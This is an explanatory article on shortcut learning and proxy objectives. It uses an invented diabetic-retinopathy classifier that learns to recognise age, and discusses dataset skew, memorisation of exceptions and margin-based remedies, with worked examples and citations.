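# Proxy objectives in machine learning: how a classifier trained to find disease can learn to read age

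## The example: an eye-disease classifier that learns to recognise old age

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system learns to optimise instead of what its designers want. The two agree on the training data but can differ on other data. Medical image classifiers, programs that sort images into diseased and healthy, provide a simple example.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It collects several thousand photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors label each one diseased or healthy. Most of the diseased patients are over 60, and most of the healthy ones are under 40. The hospital trains a classifier on these photographs, tests it on others it had set aside, and gets excellent results. Some weeks later, a 28-year-old comes in with bleeding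 plainly visible on both retinas, and the classifier labels them healthy because it has learned to recognise old eyes instead of the disease.

The hospital is invented. Its procedure is ordinary, though, and the story needs no programming error and no wrong label.

### What the disease looks like

Diabetic retinopathy is one of the most common complications of diabetes and a leading cause of blindness. Fernandes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) describe its course in *Disentanglement and Assessment of Shortcuts in Ophthalmological Retinal Imaging Exams*. Prolonged high blood glucose damages the small vessels that feed the retina, which then swell, leak or bleed. The eye may grow new vessels in response, but these tend to be fragile and can do further harm, in some cases by detaching the retina. Patients usually notice nothing in the early stages, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations.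 Software that reads photographs of the retina could make these examinations cheaper.

Several signs of the disease are visible in a photograph. Haemorrhages appear as darker red spots, as in the image that accompanied MPR News' *How can we be sure artificial intelligence is safe for medical use?* (2019). Cotton wool spots are fluffy white patches that appear where poor blood flow has made the nerve fibres swell. Both are disease features, meaning things in the image that the disease caused. Doctors grade the severity from 0 to 4. For a yes-or-no classifier, Fernandes and colleagues counted grades 0 and 1 as normal and grades 2 to 4 as "referable", meaning serious enough for a specialist.

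### How a classifier is trained

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Fernandes and colleagues shrank their photographs to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers per photograph. A neural network, the usual kind of program for this work, combines these numbers through layers of arithmetic into a single score between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability of disease. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them.

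Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on each image, called the loss. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a photograph is labelled "diseased" and the network gave that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training objective is the average loss over all the labelled photographs, which training makes as small as it can.

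Gradient descent is the standard method for doing so. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the average loss, that is, how fast the loss rises or falls as the weight increases. The training program then moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $L$ the average loss, $\nabla L$ the slopes and $\eta$ the size of the step. In practice the program estimates the slopes from a few images at a time and repeats the step thousands of times. Fernandes and colleagues used a refinement of this method with two or four images per step and a step size of 0.00001. They also used a loss that gives extra weight to the rarer class, because only about 17% of their images showed referable disease.

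A more general statement of the problem comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. Training looks for the function $h$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(x, y, h(x))]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss, and $D$ the distribution from which the labelled examples come. The training program has no access to $D$ itself, only to a sample of examples from it. Nothing in the formula refers to blood vessels. A haemorrhage affects the result only so far as using it lowers the loss, and the same is true of every mark that age leaves on the retina.

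### Why the test gives no warning

A network with millions of weights can do well on its training images by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some images back and test the finished network on those. Fernandes and colleagues had 5,164 photographs of 1,291 patients in Brazil. They used 70% for training, 10% for decisions during training, such as when to stop, and 20% for the final test. They kept each patient's photographs together so that no patient appeared in more than one set.

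A common summary of such a test is the AUC, the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If three diseased eyes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy eyes score 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased eye scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The best of the Brazilian classifiers reached 0.94.

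Testing on held-out images can reveal memorisation, but not that the invented hospital's classifier has learned to recognise age, because a random split gives the test images the same skew as the training images. In most test pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye, the diseased eye is old and the healthy one is young, so a score that simply rises with age ranks them correctly. Young diseased patients are so few that errors on them barely change the overall result. A larger test set from the same source would only estimate the same misleadingly high figure more precisely. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make this point about learning theory as a whole. Its standard guarantees extend success on examples the learner has seen to new examples under the same loss and the same distribution, but they don't establish that this success achieves what the designers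 wanted.

A toy experiment shows the problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also fit any number of new pictures with the same layout. Varying the sizes of the shapes at random would rule out pixel counting.

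Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, a type common in image work, would have prevented it from taking the shortcut in the toy example. But they also describe a pneumonia classifier that took a similar kind of shortcut. It did well on X-rays from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the share of pneumonia patients at each hospital to make its predictions.

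The new hospitals are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The shift would be severe if the hospital sent the retinopathy classifier to a clinic for young adults with diabetes. MIT's *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* describes an extreme case, in which the training data contain 100 men with pneumonia and no women with it, but the model must still work for women. A case like the 28-year-old's can occur without any shift, because she could have come to the original hospital on any day, as a rare case hidden by the average.

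A high average score can hide poor results for some patients, even when a model is tested at a new site. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports on MIT research in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average scores there stayed high. Testing more widely therefore helps only if someone checks the results for the right groups. MPR News reported that the developer of an early retinopathy system tested it on 900 people at ten sites, including inner cities and southern New Mexico, to make sure the test covered the range of people who get diabetes.

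### Goal, objective and rule

The phrase "was trained to detect retinopathy", which people would use to describe the hospital's classifier, conflates three things that have to be kept separate.

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to do, here to detect the disease in anyone who is photographed. The designers have this goal in mind and may have written it down, but the training program does not contain it. The training objective is the average loss on the labelled photographs. The learned rule is the mapping from photograph to score that the final weights compute. Nobody wrote that rule, and it can't be deduced from the objective, because many different rules give a low average loss. For this reason, a researcher quoted by Dartmouth Health resisted the word "cheating" when discussing a different X-ray model, saying it had "learned a way to solve the task given to it".

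Every label in the example is correct, so a detector of old age cannot score better on the training objective than a perfect detector of retinopathy. But it would score only slightly worse, because the two disagree on very few of the photographs.

Writers differ on whether this fault lies in the objective. The philosopher Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, identifies the objective that people put into a system with its loss function, and treats biased data as another way the system can become misaligned with human values. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the data as part of the objective. Their learning proxy consists of a loss function and a data distribution (their formal framework adds a threshold for acceptable loss). It can fail because the distribution gives too little weight to the situations that matter, even when training has minimised the loss perfectly.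 Their view suits the retinopathy case better, because if the hospital kept its loss function but used photographs of more young patients with the disease, training would minimise a different quantity.

A proxy is a quantity that agrees with the intended one in the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. In this example, the average loss is a proxy for detecting disease in everyone, and the apparent age of an eye is a proxy for disease in that eye.

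Age is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data through an association that does not hold elsewhere. Many diseases are more common in older people, so a doctor may reasonably take a patient's age into account. Age becomes a shortcut when it is linked to the disease more strongly, or in a different way, in the training photographs than among the patients the classifier will serve.

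The term comes from the 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues, who applied it to the decision rule and called the feature behind it a "shortcut feature". Machine learning researchers already knew the phenomenon as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' posture. Psychologists called it "unintended cue learning". In one of the article's examples, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour, which was surprising given their eyesight, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. The article's contribution was to treat all these as one problem under one name, and medical researchers have since adopted both the name and the definition.

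### The status of the example

The retinopathy case is an illustration. It has no known source in the literature on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and no published retinopathy classifier is known to have predicted age alone. Jarvis gives an almost identical hypothetical, in which the pneumonia X-rays shown to a model come mostly from older people, so it learns to predict pneumonia only in the old. *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia* (Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz, 2018) had earlier warned of the same danger in software that detects dementia from speech. The paper's networks could estimate a speaker's age from the same language features used to detect dementia.

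For retinopathy, the evidence that classifiers use age is suggestive at most. Fernandes and colleagues trained networks to tell patients over 50 from younger ones and reached an AUC of about 0.9, so retinal photographs contain the information that the invented classifier would need. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports a 43% gap in how often another retinal classifier missed retinopathy between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. That gap could arise even if the classifier didn't use age, for instance because one group has milder disease or supplied too few training images.

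The closest measured cases involve other diseases. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, traced part of several glaucoma classifiers' accuracy to age in a dataset where the healthy patients were younger than the sick ones. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deliberately skewed the ages in a set of chest X-rays. Models trained on the skewed set had a slightly higher average AUC than those trained on the original (0.901 against 0.882), but their error rates varied far more with the patient's age.

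## How skewed training data make age a good predictor

A classifier can learn to recognise old eyes from the hypothetical hospital's photographs only if age leaves marks on the retina that a network can detect, and those marks help predict the label within the hospital's sample. The first condition depends on eyes and cameras, while the second depends on which patients are in the sample, so it can hold at one hospital but not another.

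Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the second condition an exact form. They divide an image into the features that the disease causes, $x_Z$, and the features that reveal which group a patient belongs to, $x_A$, which here are the marks of age. The data are unbiased if, for every label $y$,

$$p(y \mid x_Z) = p(y \mid x_Z, x_A)$$

The equality means that once a network has taken the disease features into account, the signs of age add nothing to its prediction. It normally fails when the ages in the sample are skewed. The exception is a disease whose features are enough to diagnose every case, because age then adds no information, however skewed the sample is.

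### How well a network can read age

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Their paper lists age among the things researchers had not thought measurable in such images. For 12,026 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, the age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. A second test is closer to the hospital's situation, because most of its 999 patients had diabetes and had come for eye screening. The average error in that test was 3.42 years, compared with 8.48 for guessing the mean.

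Later networks estimated age slightly more accurately. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, reached an error of 2.78 years with only 3,000 participants from Qatar by averaging the estimates from four photographs of each person. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, reached 2.85 years for 71,343 UK Biobank participants, and 3.35 years when they applied the same model to a Dutch study not used to train it.

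Accuracy can fall much further when a model is tested on a different kind of patient. JST's *Tohoku University develops AI model for predicting retinal age using fundus photographs* (2026) describes a model with an error of 2.78 years on images like those it was trained on and 8.63 years on images from a British database. Its error was 3.39 years in another outside group, but that group included only 135 eyes, according to HealthDay's *AI Model of Retinal Age Can Predict Clinical Aging* (2026). In *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography*, Heatley, Enbiyaoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on people with no reported disease on 5,895 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its average error was 7.09 years overall and 10.6 years for patients aged 50 or under.

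These larger errors matter less for the hospital's classifier, which learns from the hospital's own patients. The figure of 3.42 years for diabetic patients is a better guide, because those networks had trained on photographs from the same screening service. The classifier also only has to tell old eyes from young ones, without estimating an exact age, and the hospital's two groups are mostly 20 years apart. Jones and Glocker trained networks to separate patients aged 60 and over from younger ones. The networks reached an AUC of 0.81 on a small set of retinal photographs and over 0.9 on two large collections of chest X-rays.

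Signs of age appear across much of the retina. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced the age estimate and found that the blood vessels stood out. Other work, cited by Trofimova and colleagues, points to the centre of the retina and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels, and JST reports that the Tohoku model overestimated age more in people with diabetes than in others of the same age and sex. Some of the signs a network uses to estimate age may therefore be effects of disease, and separating these from the effects of age takes special tests.

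### A worked example

Suppose the hospital has photographs of 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients. Of the diseased, 80% are old, and of the healthy, 20%. Suppose also that the network detects lesions imperfectly. It registers one in 75% of the diseased patients and, wrongly, in 25% of the healthy ones, and it does equally well in old and young eyes. The patients then fall into four groups:

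| Patient | Diseased | Healthy | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, lesion registered | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| Old, no lesion | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| Young, lesion registered | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| Young, no lesion | 50 | 600 | 8% |

Bayes' rule gives the same percentages. The odds of disease start at 1, because the two classes are the same size. A lesion multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and youth multiplies them by 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. For a young patient with a lesion the result is

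$$1 \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

and odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

Since 43% is less than half, the best yes-or-no answer for this patient is "healthy". The best answer for an old patient without a lesion is "diseased". The most accurate rule therefore follows age whenever the two cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as a rule that ignores lesions. It is right for 80% of the patients in the training data, while the lesion cue alone is right for 75%. In a clinic where age and disease are unrelated, the age rule is right for only half the patients, but the lesion cue is still right for 75%.

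Training rewards a network for using both age and lesions in its score. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, the best score based on age alone has an average loss of 0.50, the best score based on lesions alone has 0.56, and a score that combines them has 0.42. In the combined version, a lesion raises a young patient's score from 8% to 43%, which is still below the threshold, so the yes-or-no answer stays the same. The combined score has an AUC of 0.88 on the training data but about 0.63 in the clinic where age and disease are unrelated, which is worse than the 0.75 that the lesion cue achieves there by itself.

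If the network instead reads lesions correctly 90% of the time, a lesion multiplies the odds of disease by 9. The same young patient then has odds of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of disease, and is classified as diseased. In this example, when the two cues disagree, the classification follows the one that is more accurate on the training data. It therefore follows lesions once the network reads them correctly more than 80% of the time.

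This makes the case of the 28-year-old harder to explain. Her bleeding was visible, and doctors had labelled the training photographs by looking for such signs, so a network that read lesions as well as they did would hardly need age. The 75% in the example has to describe how well the network reads lesions, and the photograph may contain far more information than the network extracts. Skewed ages explain why age is worth using, but not why a network would fail to learn a visible haemorrhage. That failure has to do with the tendency of training to favour features that are easy to learn.

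Brown and colleagues tested the effect of skew on real networks using chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about 3 years older than those without it. The researchers widened this gap to 11.2 years by leaving out mainly older patients without the condition and younger patients with it. AUC then rose slightly, which they attribute to the extra information that age now carried. The networks' internal features also came to contain more information about age, although nobody had trained them to represent it. When the networks were trained on the skewed data, the error of a model that estimated age from those features fell from 11.8 years to 9.18 years.

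Sex is a more extreme example in retinal images. Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to estimate testosterone, and its estimates accounted for 54% of the variation between people. For networks trained only on women or only on men, the figure fell to 3% and 4%, respectively. The smaller training sets don't explain the drop, since a network trained on a random half of the data still reached 48%. The first network had in effect been detecting sex, which it could do easily and which is closely correlated with testosterone.

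### A real link and an artefact of sampling

In the worked example, age is unrelated to the disease outside the hospital's collection, but many diseases are related to age. Suppose that, among the patients the clinic will serve, 60% of the diseased and 40% of the healthy are old. Being young then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.40/0.60, or two thirds. If the 75% cue indicates a lesion in a young patient, the odds are 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the correct chance of disease is 67%.

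Without knowing the patient's age, one would put the chance at 75%. Taking age into account legitimately lowers it to 67%. The further drop to 43% is an artefact of sampling, because the hospital's collection exaggerates the link between age and disease. In this case, the exaggeration also reverses the answer by pushing the chance below 50%.

A causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from one thing to another that it influences, shows where the two effects come from. The disease has one arrow to the disease features in the photograph and another to the label. Age has an arrow to the marks of age. If there are no other arrows, nothing connects the marks of age to the label, and a network gains nothing by reading them. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrows that would connect them. An arrow from age to the disease means that one age group falls ill more often.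 An arrow from age to the disease features means that the same disease looks different in old and young patients. An arrow from age to the label means that doctors diagnose the two groups by different standards.

Age and the disease can also be associated without any of these arrows, if both affect who is included in the dataset. In the diagram, inclusion would then have one arrow coming from age and another from the disease. Because the network is trained only on people who were included, the two can be associated throughout its training data even though neither affects the other.

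In the example, age affects the risk of the disease, and the way the hospital selected its patients exaggerates the link. Either effect could produce the same table of 2,000 patients. Jones and colleagues stress that data alone can't distinguish such cases, and that any method for correcting a bias, or even measuring it, depends on assumptions about how the data came about. Telling the two effects apart requires knowing how the hospital found its patients, which more photographs from the same source would not show.

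As a rough guide, they suggest imagining the model in a setting free of bias and asking whether the connection would still be there. They say a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans should still use age, because age is a recognised risk factor. Forcing the model to ignore age would make its predictions worse, and it may even be right to supply age separately if the scan doesn't show it clearly enough. They contrast this with skin lesions. If racial groups differ in their access to dermatology clinics, the disease will appear more or less common in each group than it is, and a model should not learn that difference.

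A strong association between age and a disease does not prove that the link is an artefact of the dataset. In a dermatology dataset that Brown and colleagues used, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, as any doctor would expect. Using a real link correctly improves predictions for the group as a whole, but it can make them worse for unusual patients. When a disease is more common in older people, a young patient gets a lower score than an older one with the same lesion, which makes the prediction less accurate if she has the disease.

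### How the skew arises

Age most obviously becomes a good predictor when the comparison group is too young, as in the glaucoma dataset mentioned earlier. Sharma also created this problem deliberately in a second dataset, by keeping all 316 eyes with glaucoma and choosing 2,500 healthy eyes either at random or with a preference for younger patients. Favoring younger patients widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. Sharma then removed the information about age and sex from the features computed by a retinal network. This lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.030 with the random comparison group and by 0.058 with the younger one. The diseased eyes and the network were the same both times, so the choice of healthy eyes alone nearly doubled the drop.

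*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a more drastic case in a public collection of chest X-rays for detecting Covid-19. All the images labeled "normal" or other viral pneumonia came from children, while the Covid-19 patients were mainly older adults. The researchers discovered this only because they had produced pictures of the regions that influenced the classifier. Some pictures highlighted parts of the shoulder, which medical experts recognized as places where children's bones are still growing.

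Researchers often have to combine images from several sources, which adds another skew. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification* points out that most public Covid-19 collections had no images of patients without Covid-19 from the same medical centre, so researchers took those from elsewhere. Centres use different scanners and settings, so a network may learn to recognise the centre, as the pneumonia classifier described earlier did. If one centre supplies mostly old, diseased patients and another mostly young, healthy ones, then age, scanner and label are all correlated. Hospitals also usually X-ray children at lower radiation settings, which gives a network a second way to tell them from adults.

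Selection within a single hospital can have the same result, depending on how patients are selected. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish several cases in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. If a hospital selects by diagnosis alone, for instance to collect equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, it changes how common the disease appears but not what diseased and healthy eyes look like. This is fairly easy to correct, because the only extra information needed is how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. If one in ten has it, the 67% calculated above becomes 18%.

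Selection can make age a good predictor of disease when a person's chance of being photographed depends on age and disease together. Suppose a town has 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy people, and half of each group is old. The hospital photographs 80% of the old people with the disease but only 20% of the young ones, because the young seldom attend its eye clinic. It finds healthy people among students and staff, so it photographs 80% of the young healthy people and 20% of the old. Its collection then contains 400 old and 100 young people with the disease, and 100 old and 400 young people without it. These are the proportions of the worked example, even though age and disease are unrelated in the town. If the hospital had instead photographed four times as large a share of the old as of the young, whether ill or not, the people in its collection would have been older, but age would still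 have been unrelated to disease.

Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, and it can also run the other way. An eye hospital might see nearly everyone with severe retinopathy, while its patients without it are mainly older people with other complaints. Among its patients, being younger would then suggest severe disease. The Moorfields data have a similar pattern. In Heatley and colleagues' sample, which included only people aged 40 or over, patients with diabetes but no retinopathy had an average age of 64.1. Those with the proliferative form, the advanced stage in which new vessels grow, averaged 56.5. A classifier trained to tell these two groups apart could score better by treating younger eyes as more suspicious, the opposite of the mistake in the earlier example of an invented hospital. The averages don't show whether the pattern comes from selection or from a real difference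 between the patients.

Finally, the labels may be less reliable for one age group. The invented hospital's labels were all correct, but suppose that doctors overlook a quarter of the cases among the young. Take a sign that means disease 80% of the time at any age. In the labels it will mean disease 80% of the time in old patients and 60% in young ones. What a network makes of this depends on how well it can read age. Jones and Glocker express the point by writing the prediction for an image as an average over the groups $a$ that the patient might belong to:

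$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

If the image clearly shows that the patient is young, the sum reduces to the figure for the young, and the network learns to give 60%. If the image gives no clue to age and the two groups are equally common, the network learns to give everyone 70%, which spreads the error that affected only the young across both groups. A test on held-out images would not reveal the problem in either case, because the same doctors labelled those images too.

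Jones and Glocker tested the effect of mislabelling one group of patients, using eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient characteristic. In each, they relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained networks on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. They found no significant loss of accuracy wherever the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the networks tended to lose more accuracy on the mislabelled group the easier it was to recognise. The AUC for recognising age is above 0.9 in chest X-rays but 0.81 in their retinal photographs. The retinal collection is so small, however, that a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

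## Why training settles on age even when the disease is visible

In the worked example, age was useful because the network misread a quarter of the lesions. Suppose instead that every diseased eye shows a haemorrhage, no healthy eye does, and the network has enough weights to detect every haemorrhage. A rule based on haemorrhages alone would then label every training photograph correctly and could bring the average loss arbitrarily close to zero. Age would add no information, but networks trained on data like this often still rely on the shortcut.

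*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues made each image by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the label. Every network they trained used only the digit, and swapping the vehicle for another made no difference. Larger networks and combinations of several networks also used only the digit.

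Networks tend to learn a simple rule that fits the training data, even if a more complex one would work as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which the paper calls the feature's availability. In one experiment, classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. The classifiers relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Signs of age that are spread across the retina's vessels may likewise be more available than a haemorrhage a few pixels wide.

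Availability describes the tendency but does not explain why training fails to correct it. Different explanations attribute this failure to the loss function, the order in which the model learns features, the amount of data, or the way the data cluster.

### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the puzzle in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input made up of $d$ numbers:

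$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad z = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } \rho \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-\rho \end{cases}, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2})$$

In the eye example, the first number is apparent age, which agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of cases and is $B$ times as large as the lesion signal. The second number is the lesion signal, which gives the label exactly. The rest, $\delta$, are random numbers unrelated to the disease, like the incidental details that make each photograph unique.

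The researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, then tested it on 1,000 examples in which age agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A rule that used only the lesion would have been right every time in both sets. The trained model got 100% of the training examples right but less than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck at a poor solution. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where age agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

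Age alone would have given the wrong answer for the roughly 100 exceptions in the training set, but the model got them right by memorizing their random numbers. Each example has 298 of these numbers, which make it nearly unique, and the weights can store those of the exceptions. The model has not memorized the numbers of a new exception, so it falls back on age. A retinal photograph also has plenty of detail that a model could memorize, since the branching of the vessels differs from person to person.

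Training ends there because of how the loss depends on the margin, which is the label multiplied by the model's score. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps shrinking as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore continues to enlarge the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights of a linear model trained this way approach, up to an overall scale, the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

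Age is cheap by this measure because its values are large. As an invented illustration, take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are exceptions, with 10,000 incidental details in each photograph:

- **Lesions alone:** a weight of 1 on the lesion gives everyone a margin of 1, at a cost of $1^2 = 1$.
- **Age alone:** a weight of 0.1 on age gives the 980 typical patients a margin of 1, at a cost of 0.01. The 20 exceptions get a margin of $-1$.
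- **Age and fingerprints:** each exception needs another 2 from its fingerprint. Adding up the 20 fingerprints, each multiplied by its label, and scaling the sum by 2/10,000 gives weights that provide this. They cost about $4 \times 20/10{,}000 = 0.008$.

The fingerprint weights also shift the other patients' margins slightly, because any two photographs match a little by chance. Somewhat larger weights make up for this and bring the total to about 0.03, which is still only about a thirtieth of the total for the lesion rule.

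Puli and colleagues proved a general version. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $k$ the number of exceptions, and $w_z$ and $w_y$ the final weights on the shortcut and the lesion. If $n$ is large enough, $k < n/10$, $d \geq C_1 k \log(3n)$ and $B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$, then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$

$$B\,w_z > w_y$$

The model gives more weight to age than to the lesion. On new exceptions, the fingerprint weights add only random noise, so the model is right at most half the time.

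However, the theorem does not cover the experiment. Its proof uses a constant $C_1$ in the millions, so 300 dimensions are far too few to satisfy the conditions. The proof establishes that the mechanism exists, and the experiment shows a similar failure at a much smaller scale.

This model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, which rules out a common explanation for memorisation, that the model has more weights than examples. A two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 examples failed in the same way. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for memorisation, raised test accuracy only to about 50%. Stronger penalties made the results worse because the lesion needs a larger weight than age does.

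Other work supports the role of memorised noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compared training with and without noise specific to each example in a similar small problem. Without the noise, the model learned the shortcut first but later moved to the correct feature, because it could not get the exceptions right any other way. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small share of the neurons in deep networks does this memorising, which makes accuracy high on exceptions seen in training and low on new ones.

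### Training for equal margins

If large margins are the problem, a different loss might solve it. Puli and colleagues proved that when their linear problem has fewer weights than examples, a model with the same margin on every training example must rely on the lesion alone. Any weight on age raises the margins of typical patients and lowers those of exceptions. The model can't use random details to even out the difference, because it has more patients to fit than weights to adjust.

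The ordinary loss does not encourage equal margins, since it keeps falling as long as all the margins grow, however unequal they are. The researchers therefore tested four "margin-control" losses, which fall as the margin rises to some threshold and then rise again. One of them, which other researchers had already proposed for a different reason, adds a penalty on the size of the score $f(x)$:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda\, |f(x)|^2$$

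These losses raised test accuracy on the linear problem to 100% or close to it. The researchers then tried them on three standard benchmarks, two with images and one with text, and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The figures below are averages of two runs, for which the researchers chose the training settings without using group information.

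| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Ordinary loss | Margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses performed better than the ordinary loss, but the group with the highest error rate was still misclassified more than 20% of the time on every benchmark. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels, which the researchers found in CelebA.

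The learning rate (the size of the training step) and the penalty on large weights also matter. On CelebA, changing them moved worst-group accuracy under the ordinary loss by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports that high learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts.

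### Learning age first

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias explains only the early part of training, not why a network fails to learn the better feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, offer an answer that does not involve memorisation, because the network in their analysis gets new examples at every step.

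Every input in the problem is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two inputs differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The remaining inputs are noise.

In a retinal image, the first input might record whether a spot is bright or dark, and the second whether the surrounding tissue is bright or dark. A dark spot on bright tissue could be a haemorrhage, and a bright spot on dark tissue could be a cotton wool spot, but a spot that matches its surroundings is not a sign of disease. The network therefore has to compare both inputs to detect disease, whereas it can read age, the shortcut, from just one.

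The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The analysis divides training into three phases.

**Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on age takes the same sign as its output weight, so neurons that raise the disease score come to respond to old age.

**Phase Ib** brings exponential growth in the weights on age. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta$ the initial size of the weights and $C$ a constant, the changes at each step are roughly

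$$\Delta |w_{\text{age}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{age}}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta |w_{\text{lesion}}| \lesssim \eta\,|w_{\text{lesion}}| + \eta\,\theta\,\frac{(\log d)^{C}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

At each step, the weights on age and on the lesion pattern both grow in proportion to their current size and also gain a fixed amount, which is much smaller for the lesion pattern when there are many inputs. Early in training, the lesion pattern affects learning only when it determines whether a neuron switches on, which rarely happens while its weight is small. By the end of this phase, the network's answers on typical data depend only on age.

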